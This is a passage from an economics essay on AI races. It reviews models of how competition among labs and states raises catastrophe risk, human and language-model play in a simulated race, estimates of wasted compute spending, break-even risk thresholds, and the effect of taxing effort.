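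A small number of teams would limit the danger without removing it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams are enough for a risk of 50 percent or more when enmity and µ are both 1, and in Gan's main example two teams are enough for a risk of 53 percent. But because entry costs prevent some teams from joining, the risk need not keep climbing towards certainty.

### Evidence that could settle the question

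The most useful thing to know is whether a lab that is behind can still cause a catastrophe. Evaluators could test leading and trailing labs' models for the same dangerous abilities and measure how long the trailing labs take to catch up. If several labs' models had these abilities at the same time, every-team risk would be the better assumption. Testing whether the models fail in the same situations would show how much the labs' risks overlap.

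It would also help to know where a new lab's resources come from. If chip factories are already working at full capacity, a new lab gets chips that would have gone to another lab, so assuming a fixed pool is reasonable. If the new lab's money pays for new factories, each entrant adds to the total, as in Gan's model.

Whether competition makes labs less careful is harder to measure. Researchers could compare the share of compute that labs use for safety, or the time they spend testing a model, before and after a rival enters, but labs rarely publish this data. New labs also tend to appear when progress is fast, and fast progress might shorten testing even without a new rival. Better evidence would come from a lab that entered or left the race for reasons unrelated to the pace of progress, such as a legal dispute or a founder's death.

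Experiments avoid that problem, because the researcher can randomly assign people to races with two, five or ten players. Using AI models as players would be cheaper, but *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models follow extreme policies in idealised AI races and that people's choices vary more. Even experiments with people playing for small sums would show only whether having more players changes their willingness to cut corners, not how dangerous it is to cut them.

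## Does the shared danger hold the racers back?

The people who build AI would suffer in the same catastrophe as everyone else, so fear might slow a race even if nobody enforced a limit. In the Tullock contest with catastrophe risk, it slows the race somewhat, because teams try less hard when they have more to lose (a larger ℓ). In other models, the results range from no restraint to a voluntary halt. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about what would happen if one racer held back.

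### A loss that cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan models two countries that could each deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I and, in the simplest case, takes the whole prize, V. With probability P the system causes a catastrophe instead, which destroys the prize and costs each country D. The expected payoffs are

going first: (1 − P)·V − P·D − I

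going second: −P·D

P·D appears in both lines, so it drops out when a country compares them. The country prefers to go first whenever (1 − P)·V is greater than I, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose that the prize is 50, deployment costs 10, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and D is 1,000. (These numbers are invented.) Going first is worth 45 − 100 − 10 = −65, and going second is worth −100. Each country would rather go first, even though it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. Here it runs from a prize of about 11 to one of about 122. If D were 10,000, it would run to about 1,122. A worse catastrophe makes deployment a bad bet over a wider range of prizes, but it deters nobody. (Firms in a crowded market also race at a negative expected value in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.)

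The comparison leaves out the case where neither country deploys. Both then get 0, which is better than −65. A country that expected its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too, and each deploys only because it expects the other to. Tan takes that expectation as given, on the grounds that the race is already under way. Tan gives the same reason for the difference from the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two countries choose before a race begins and can both hold back if the danger is large enough.

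The arithmetic suggests a general test. Let P_go be the chance of catastrophe if a country goes ahead, and P_hold the chance if it holds back, allowing for whatever its rival then does. The loss changes the value of going ahead, compared with holding back, by −(P_go − P_hold)·D. It cancels only if the two chances are equal. With the numbers above, P_go is 10 percent, and the effect of D depends on the rival:

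| If the country holds back, its rival | P_hold | Effect of a larger D |
|---|---|---|
| deploys an equally safe system | 10% | None |
| deploys a riskier system | 20% | Makes going first more attractive |
| deploys a very slightly safer system | 9.9% | Deters the country once D exceeds 35,000 |
| holds back too | 0% | Deters the country once D exceeds 350 |

So the loss cancels only when a country's own action leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged and the loss is the same whoever deploys. If the country that deployed an uncertified system also forfeited a deposit, as Tan proposes, the deposit would not cancel because the other country would not lose it.

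Tan contrasts the main case with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike. But when a country thinks its rival is careless, a greater danger makes it more willing to deploy first, which speeds up the race. If the rival's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and D is 1,000, the country would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, since its expected loss is 110 if it goes first and 200 if the rival does. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong and may be hurrying because of that mistake.

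Exact cancellation looks like a special case. When D is enormous, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between the two chances of catastrophe can outweigh the prize. Tan's own model gives a reason to expect a difference, because safety improves with research time. If holding back delayed the first deployment by even a few weeks, it would lower the chance of catastrophe. The payoffs leave out this effect because they compare going first and going second at the same moment.

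### Stopping when a rival can see it

In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the race, so nobody can respond to a rival's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* allows a response. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and exists only during development, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

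If two firms are level and one stops, the danger is no lower at first, because the other keeps advancing. But the second firm now decides alone whether the danger continues. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of ending them, the firm should continue, stopping only once the monthly risk exceeds the 3 percent gain.

This rule gives two thresholds. At the upper one, the hazard equals the proportional gain from advancing when the firms are level. The lower one is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. When each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped, the frontier ends up between the two thresholds in every equilibrium. Neither firm goes past the upper threshold, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and want to stop too. The frontier reaches at least the lower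 threshold because, in this model, a rival's progress never makes a firm's own next step less valuable.

The shared danger does stop the firms from racing, but it may stop them late. In one of the paper's examples, progress raises the prize by 30 percent per period, firms win a larger share of it by being ahead, and the hazard starts at 20 percent per period and grows by 40 percent. With a moderate reward for being ahead, the thresholds work out to about 1.9 and 3.5 periods. The chance of disaster is 44 percent by the lower threshold and 78 percent by the upper one. If the firms split the prize evenly whatever they did, they would stop after one period, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. All these figures assume that the firms consider only their own future profits, not harm to outsiders.

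A firm that already earns a lot may stop sooner. In an example with ordinary product competition, a larger market makes both thresholds come earlier, because the next improvement adds proportionally less to profits that are already high.

The result changes if existing systems stay dangerous after development stops. A firm then bears the present hazard whether it stops or not, so only the added hazard from going further can restrain it. The firm continues if its proportional gain in profits exceeds the increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the present hazard. For example, if the discount rate is 5 percent, the present hazard is 1 percent and the next step adds half a percentage point to the hazard, the firm stops unless the step raises profits by more than 8.3 percent. If the present hazard is 11 percent, the threshold falls to about 3.1 percent. A firm that expects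 to lose everything soon has less to protect, so in this version a higher present hazard can make the race longer.

### Slow news and low trust

Real labs would not learn immediately that a rival had stopped, so Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before the news arrives. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind while its rival's work keeps both in danger. If the news is slow enough, a firm never benefits from stopping first against a rival that will continue until it hears the news. It is then an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes, although there are other equilibria in which they stop.

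In the paper's main example, continued racing brings disaster after one period on average, and the firms keep racing indefinitely only if the average detection delay exceeds 15 periods. Even very slow detection can be enough to make them stop, because stopping together is worth about eight and a half times as much as racing forever. With a shorter delay the firms always stop eventually, but they may overshoot the upper threshold because each would like the other to stop first.

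Distrust does more damage. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm is either sensible or of a kind that never stops, and that news takes two periods on average to arrive. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is sensible below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between about 9 and 17 percent, sensible firms may all stop at once or never stop. Above that, restraint becomes much more likely. When each firm has an even chance of being sensible, two sensible firms race forever at most about 4 percent of the time.

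The other cases are less reassuring. With even odds for each firm, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the two doesn't fear disaster and never stops, which makes disaster certain whatever the other does.

Faster detection can even make things worse. A firm that doubts its rival may prefer to keep going until it has proof that the rival has stopped, and quick detection makes waiting more attractive. If each firm gives its rival an 8 percent chance of being sensible, sensible firms can stop together when the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 periods. With a delay between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.6 periods, restraint becomes possible again because a firm that stops first soon gets a response.

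### Pacing development to match safety

Firms can also slow down without stopping for good. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

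Each firm can race, slow down, pause or resume at any time. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above a safety threshold. This threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than capability does at full-speed development. The two most important strategies are one in which both firms race forever and one in which firms level with the threshold develop just fast enough to stay there. In the second, a leader may also wait for a rival that has fallen behind.

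An example with invented numbers shows when each strategy is an equilibrium. Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 15 percent. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as capability does at full speed, and that the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

1. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by 20 − 15 = 5 percent a year. If both pace at half speed, it grows by 2.5 percent. Racing is better for both of them if the hazard is below the difference of 2.5 percent a year, and no equilibrium of the kind studied here then has them pacing forever.
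2. A firm that is ahead of a rival who never slows down gives up half of its own 20 percent growth by keeping to the safety threshold. This is worthwhile if the hazard is above 10 percent a year, so racing forever stops being an equilibrium. Pacing still is one.
3. Between 2.5 and 10 percent, both strategies are equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

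The general test explains the middle range. When a firm is level with a rival that keeps racing, it cannot lower the danger by slowing down, because the rival will still advance the frontier. A firm that is ahead can lower the danger by slowing down, at least until the rival catches up.

Pacing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater or safety research is faster. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the two limits would fall to 1 and 4 percent. Patience also helps if the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later in the race.

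The shared danger does not hold firms back if safety has fallen too far behind. With a hazard of 7 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, evenly matched firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about six and a half years. Otherwise they race, because during a long pause they would lose years of growth while the danger continued.

Labs also use models internally before releasing them, and a firm could race in secret during that lag. In the same example, firms can keep pacing despite a lag of almost ten years if the hazard is 7 percent, but only about 11 months if it is 3 percent. At the lower hazard, racing is nearly as good as pacing, so even a small hidden lead is tempting. Secrecy therefore does the most harm where the danger is just large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

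### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about states. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for safety. A state that pauses can still get there first, but is less likely to. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a racing state gets there first and zero if a pausing state does.

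The paper's formulas show why the loss doesn't cancel here. Suppose the states are equally capable and luck plays a small part. If one races and the other pauses, the racer wins 82 percent of the time. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 15 percent if both race, about 12.3 percent if one does, and zero if neither does. A state always lowers the risk by pausing, but by less than 3 percentage points if its rival races, compared with more than 12 if its rival pauses.

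Roussel and colleagues measure the cost of a catastrophe, C, in multiples of the value of a safe win. The table below shows the values of C at which the outcome changes for equally capable states. The last row departs from the paper's model by cutting the risk to 1 percent while leaving the speed gained by racing unchanged.

| Case | States race if C is below | States pause whatever the rival does if C is above |
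|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the winner's gain | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes all, little luck, 1% risk | 38 | 171 |

Between the two values, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. A pause is easier to reach when the reward for winning is smaller or when it is less certain who would win.

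When capabilities are uneven, fear of catastrophe restrains the state that is already likely to win more than the one that might overtake it. Suppose one state has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. When C is 2, that state pauses whatever its rival does, and the weaker state races because the leader's pause gives it an opening.

A C of 9 may seem far too low if a catastrophe means extinction, and with a high enough C the model predicts that both states pause. Neither has paused, so either their leaders think the danger is much smaller than 15 percent or the model leaves out something important. The last row suggests that the first explanation could be a large part of the answer, since a government that put the risk at 1 percent would need to think a catastrophe 171 times as bad as a safe win is good before it paused alone. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions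 are changing, and cite opinion polls, new government safety institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a 2023 summit in the United Kingdom. These are signs of concern, but none required a state to give up a lead.

### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and had each run a company in a technology race. They recruited 471 people from 2024 onwards, and 340 completed the experiment.

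In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied. The winner, or each company in a tie, then risked losing everything it had earned. The chance of that loss was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

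In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent and 7 when it is 90 percent, so both do slightly better than with Safe only at the lowest of these risks. But even at the highest risk, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does expects about 99 points, because that one choice wins the whole prize and carries only a 10 percent chance of losing it.

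The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. People chose Unsafe more often when the maximum was 10 percent, a condition the researchers added later. A player's attitude to risk, measured beforehand in a separate gambling task, did not predict how the player would race.

The rival's behaviour better predicted what a player would do. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival had chosen Unsafe as after a rival had chosen Safe. This fits the idea that restraint depends on what people expect from others, but the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not control what rivals chose.

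The evidence that players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe is weaker. This tendency was clearest when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but even then it was barely statistically significant in the fullest analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were behind were estimated to be less likely to choose it again than players who were ahead.

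Only the winner bears the risk in this game. A player who loses the race keeps all earlier earnings, even if the winner has a setback. Holding back therefore protects a player far more than it would protect a lab from a real AI catastrophe, which a reckless rival could cause. The experiment tests risk-taking under competition, not care for outsiders, and it can't show whether players would give up on caution if a rival could destroy everything anyway. In a better test, a setback would wipe out both players' earnings and some money belonging to people outside the game.

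### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* tests seven language models on the same two-player game, with 60 records of play from each. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models. People used all eleven patterns of play that the researchers identified, while most of the models used only a few.

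Claude Opus 5 responded to the risk more sharply than people did. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. But the models' choices depended heavily on wording. Describing a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models the researchers tested this way. Because one sentence of description can change the results this much, they are weak evidence of how a model would act in a real race.

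Some models may not understand the game. The researchers tested how well another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models in the main comparison.

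Two of the models also played races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. Adding players also changed the payoff in each round and made the instructions longer, so these 180 races cannot isolate the effect of having more rivals. As in the two-player game, only a winner could suffer a setback.

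## How large is the added harm beside the wasted effort?

If fear of a shared disaster only partly restrains the racers, an AI race both wastes effort and adds danger. Company accounts let us estimate the waste to within a factor of about ten. The added danger is much less certain, so it helps to work out how large it would have to be for the expected harm to exceed the waste.

### How much of the spending is waste

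Five technology companies may spend $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which is far more than the value of the wasted effort. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts Amazon's share at $220 billion and Microsoft's at about $170 billion, and gives upper limits of $205 billion for Alphabet, $145 billion for Meta and $88 billion for SpaceX, which includes xAI. Much of this capacity serves other businesses. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

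The labs' own spending is a better starting point. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Customers pay for a lot of this. Anthropic's stock market filing shows an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its revenue covered about 96 percent of its operating costs (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting charge for the increased value of notes held by investors, which used no chips or labour. OpenAI is further from covering its costs. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026,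 according to people familiar with its finances (The Information 2026, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*).

Profits and losses don't measure waste, though. A lab can lose money on research that nobody else has done, or make a profit while repeating a rival's work. Waste is most likely in research and development, where several labs may pay to discover the same thing. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development and serving users. It puts Anthropic's spending that year at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving users.

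Some of that research is valuable to others, even when the leading companies do it only to stay ahead. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work, and that companies further behind should be able to learn from them and avoid much of that spending.

These figures give a rough range for the waste. OpenAI had about 28 percent of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025. If the others spend in proportion, the five will spend about $175 billion on compute in 2026, and about half of that, nearly $90 billion, will go to research and development. The waste is about $9 billion a year if the race accounts for a tenth of this research, and about $90 billion if it accounts for all of it. The calculations below use $10 billion and $100 billion. They also use the full $828 billion, which is too high even if the waste includes salaries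 and Chinese developers, which the range leaves out.

### What people would pay to avoid a small risk of death

Economists value safety by what people give up to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Jones reports that US government agencies use about this figure or more for an average American. At $10 million per life, avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but the risk threatens all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more.

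The response to Covid-19 is rough evidence that people do give up income on this scale to reduce a risk of death. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people, faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, cut back their activity. Jones finds the comparison suggestive but doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

To work out how much a society should spend on reducing AI risk, Jones also needs to know how well the spending works.

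1. If nobody spends anything, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone ten years from now.
2. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
3. After ten years people have less life left to lose, so Jones values a life at that point at about 120 times a year's consumption. Removing the removable risk is then worth 0.5 percent of 120, or 60 percent of a year's GDP.
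4. Society keeps raising its spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing risk as it would have done as consumption.

The best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This amount falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large or if a life is worth $5 million, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if one future generation as large as the present one is also counted. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

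In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent and everything else in the main example stays the same, because spending removes too little of the risk to be worthwhile. At $10 million per life, a risk of that size still costs each person $10,000, or $3.4 trillion for the 340 million people in the United States. Only this cost matters for a comparison with wasted effort, not how much to spend on reducing the risk.

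Apart from the 29.5 percent, these figures give no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis, without special concern for the distant future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

### The break-even probability

Let W be the waste and L the outside loss in a catastrophe. If racing raises the probability of catastrophe by ΔP, the expected harm is ΔP·L. Harm equals waste when

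ΔP = W/L.

The λL rule makes the same comparison per unit of effort, but totals are easier to use here. If a catastrophe killed everyone in the United States, L would be 340 million times $10 million, or $3,400 trillion. The expected loss from an added catastrophe probability of about 0.003 percent, or 3 in 100,000, would then equal $100 billion of wasted effort. The table gives the break-even point under other assumptions.

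| Deaths in the catastrophe | Value per life | Waste of $10 billion | Waste of $100 billion | Waste of $828 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | $1 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Everyone in the US | $10 million | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.02% |
| Everyone in the US | $5 million | 0.0006% | 0.006% | 0.05% |
| 100 million people worldwide | $1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
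| 1.3 million Americans, as in Covid-19 | $10 million | 0.08% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

(The $1 million figure is an assumption. Jones gives values only for the United States, and people in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety.)

The break-even risk depends most on the size of the catastrophe. Halving the value of a life only doubles the break-even, but replacing the death of every American with a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 multiplies it by about 260. A few added chances in 100,000 of extinction are enough to match $100 billion of waste, whereas for a Covid-scale disaster racing would have to add nearly a percentage point of risk. Someone who is sure that AI could never do more harm than Covid-19 did in the United States could therefore reasonably think that waste is the larger cost.

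One can fairly object to using $10 million per life for large risks, because the total of $3,400 trillion is more than a hundred times the country's annual output and nobody could pay it. If AI had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, Americans could not each pay $5 million to avoid it. But the break-even involves only small risks and small payments. A waste of $100 billion is about $290 for each American, and the matching risk is 3 in 100,000. People make trades of about this size when they pay extra for a safer car.

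The break-even also leaves out what people gain if a race brings useful AI sooner. Suppose that racing brings forward by one year an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent. With average consumption at $56,000, that is worth $5,600 a person, enough to offset an added risk of 0.056 percent. If the AI also prevented a tenth of that year's deaths, that would offset about another 0.09 percentage points, since roughly 0.9 percent of Americans die each year. On these assumptions, racing does more good than harm unless it adds about 0.15 percentage points of risk, some 50 times the break-even risk for $100 billion of waste. The benefits therefore matter a great deal to whether a race is worth having, but they don't change whether the added risk outweighs the wasted effort.

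### How much risk racing adds in Gan's model

The break-even is only a threshold, so we also need an estimate of how much risk racing actually adds. In Gan's main example, three racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs jointly, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 6 percent, so racing adds about 69 percentage points.

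Racing labs go faster than the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds (the hazard externality). Gan separates these two effects by removing one at a time. The table shows how each changes the hurdle for accepting another month of delay.

| What drives the labs' speed | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Catastrophe probability |
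|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest from the full race lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total fall from 75 to 6. If a rule first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds, the risk drops to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6, which is 39 percent of the total fall. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65 percent of the fall.

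The order in which a policy removes the two effects matters because they multiply. Counting only a third of the hazard multiplies the common rule's hurdle by 3, and the contest multiplies it by 11. Together they raise it from 0.25 to about 8.3 percent a month, while either one alone leaves the labs fairly slow. Whichever effect is removed first therefore accounts for most of the combined change, so no single figure is the contest's true share. If "racing" means only the contest for the prize, it adds between 27 and 63 percentage points, depending on the order.

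Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, which the common rule lowers to 3.8 percent, so racing adds 21 points. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of that gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, for an average of 44 percent. The contest now multiplies the hurdle by only about 2.3, less than the factor of 3 from the hazard externality.

The contest's role shrinks when the danger is lower because Gan imposed the 50 percent research share instead of estimating it, and fitted the contest's decisiveness to match. The contest therefore accounts for whatever speed the other forces can't explain, and less is left over when the danger is lower. The 50 percent figure has some precedent, since OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025. But Gan's takeoff period starts only when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and nobody has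 observed what research share labs choose in those conditions.

If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, the fit fails. At 10 percent, a month's delay would cut the cumulative hazard by only 0.63 percent when labs put half their compute into research. That is less than the 0.75 percent hurdle they would have with no contest, so they would put more than half their compute into research even if speed won them nothing. As the full-speed risk falls towards the limit, the share of the gap that closes when the contest is removed first drops from 69 percent to 58 percent at a risk of 20 percent, 35 percent at a risk of 15 percent, and zero at the limit. When the fit fails, this method can't measure how much of the danger comes from the contest, but that doesn't mean racing is safe.

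The total added risk depends less on the fit than the split does, but it still depends on the assumed danger. With the contest's decisiveness held fixed, the total ranges from 62 to 71 points as the takeoff period varies from 9 to 36 months. If safety research is twice as productive, the total falls to about 40 points.

All of these are far above the break-even. At $100 billion a year, an 18-month race wastes $150 billion, which equals the expected harm from an added risk of about 0.0044 percentage points if a catastrophe would kill everyone in the United States. The 21 points in Gan's lower case are nearly 5,000 times as much. Gan's numbers describe a scenario, so the ratio isn't a measurement. But for the waste to outweigh the added harm in an extinction-level race, the model's added risk would have to be several thousand times too high.

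### A model in which racing may add nothing

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft student thesis, combines Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction with the race in *Racing to the Precipice*. It keeps Jones's central numbers, under which each unit of AI use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Two teams choose how much AI to use, the more advanced team wins, and the loser gets 30 percent less consumption than the winner.

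A planner would therefore stop after 40 units, as in Jones's model, with a 67 percent chance of survival. If the leading team starts only 1.8 units ahead, it has to use 139 units to deter its rival. Currie's formula gives a 25 percent chance of survival in that case, so racing adds 42 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. But with a lead of at least 3.6 units, the leader can stop where the planner would and still win, so racing adds no risk.

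Currie's planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, while Gan's common rule allows only 6 percent. Racing looks less harmful when compared with a planner who would have taken large risks anyway. Any estimate of the added risk therefore depends partly on what the labs would have done without a race, which nobody can observe.

### Surveys and forecasts

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was above 10 percent. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, which Gan uses for the lower case. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, as did the AI Futures Project. The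 survey dates from 2023 and Samotsvety's forecast from 2022, so neither reflects the large advances since then.

The survey's medians are below 11.8 percent, where Gan's fit fails, but they are estimates of overall risk, while Gan assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. If such a takeoff has a 40 percent chance of happening and accounts for all the danger, an overall risk of 10 percent implies a 25 percent risk given a takeoff, and an overall risk of 5 percent implies 12.5 percent. The survey is therefore compatible with Gan's lower case, and also with a risk so low that the model barely works, but it gives little support to a risk of 75 percent.

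None of these figures measures how much risk racing adds. To measure that, a survey would have to ask the same people how likely a catastrophe is if labs race and how likely it is if a common rule binds them all. But even if racing accounts for only a small share of the danger, the expected harm it adds could exceed the wasted effort. If the total risk is 5 percent and racing is responsible for a hundredth of it, racing adds 0.05 percentage points. That is about 17 times the break-even level, at which the expected harm from the death of every American equals $100 billion of waste.

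### Are such probabilities too uncertain to use?

Many people distrust calculations of this kind. The Indian newspaper DT Next calls the risk figures Jones gathered "estimates, or guesstimates". Jones admits the question at first seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics."

The sceptic has specific reasons to doubt the estimates of added harm. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but no AI has caused an extinction, so there is no record to check forecasts against. The survey's answers changed with the wording of the question, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view. When L is thousands of trillions of dollars, almost any probability someone might suggest makes the expected harm larger than the waste. The same reasoning could assign a vast expected harm to any activity that someone can imagine leading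 to extinction.

The break-even calculation partly answers this, because it only requires judging whether the added risk is above or below about 3 in 100,000, not believing that it is 75 percent or even 5 percent. A person who says it is below is also making a very precise claim about a poorly understood technology. Leaving the risk out because it is uncertain has the same effect on the total as setting it to zero. For AI there are also specific reasons to expect some added danger, such as the pressure on labs to cut safety testing. Most imagined routes to extinction lack such reasons.

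This reply works against someone who thinks the danger that racing adds is too uncertain to count, but not against someone who doubts that racing adds any. A faster race might lower the chance of catastrophe if it shortened the time people are exposed to poorly controlled systems, or put a more careful lab in front. A reduction of 3 in 100,000 would then make up for $100 billion of duplicated research. Better accounts of the labs' spending would do little to settle this disagreement, because even the full $828 billion is worth only about as much as a change of a hundredth of a percentage point in the risk to everyone in the world, whether racing raises or lowers it.

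## Policies that cut waste and policies that cut danger

Which policies look worthwhile depends on which cost is measured, because even a tiny change in catastrophe risk can outweigh billions of dollars of duplicated research. Some policies reduce both the waste and the risk. Others reduce the risk but leave the waste the same or make it worse, and a few may do the reverse.

### Making effort more expensive

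In the basic Tullock contest, a higher price of effort doesn't change how much the players spend. If n players compete for a prize V and each unit of effort costs c, total effort is V(n−1)/(nc), so total spending is V(n−1)/n, which doesn't depend on c. Ten players competing for a prize of 100 spend 90 in total at any price, and doubling the price halves their effort.

Someone who judged the contest by total spending would see no benefit in the higher price. But if effort endangers outsiders, halving it is worth a lot. With a cost of c per unit, the equilibrium condition in the Tullock contest with catastrophe risk becomes

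V(n−1)/(nX) = c·e^(λX) + λ(V/n + ℓ).

In one example, ten teams compete with λ = 0.002 and would lose only the prize in a catastrophe. Doubling c, the cost per unit of effort, cuts their total effort from 76 to 41 and the probability of catastrophe from 14.1 to 7.9 percent. Their total spending rises from 76 to 82, because the prize is more likely to survive and so is worth spending more to win.

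How much of that spending is wasted depends on where the money goes. If chips have become harder to make, the teams use up resources worth 82. If the government has put a tax of 1 on each unit of effort, the teams use up resources worth only 41, and the other half of the 82 is tax revenue, which can pay for something useful.

Halving the prize, or making each unit of effort half as dangerous, has exactly the same effect on the risk:

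| Change | Total effort | Total spending | Resources used up | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 | 76 | 14.1% |
| Effort takes twice the resources | 41 | 82 | 82 | 7.9% |
| A tax doubles the price of effort | 41 | 82 | 41 | 7.9% |
| The prize is worth half as much | 41 | 41 | 41 | 7.9% |
| Effort is half as dangerous | 82 | 82 | 82 | 7.9% |

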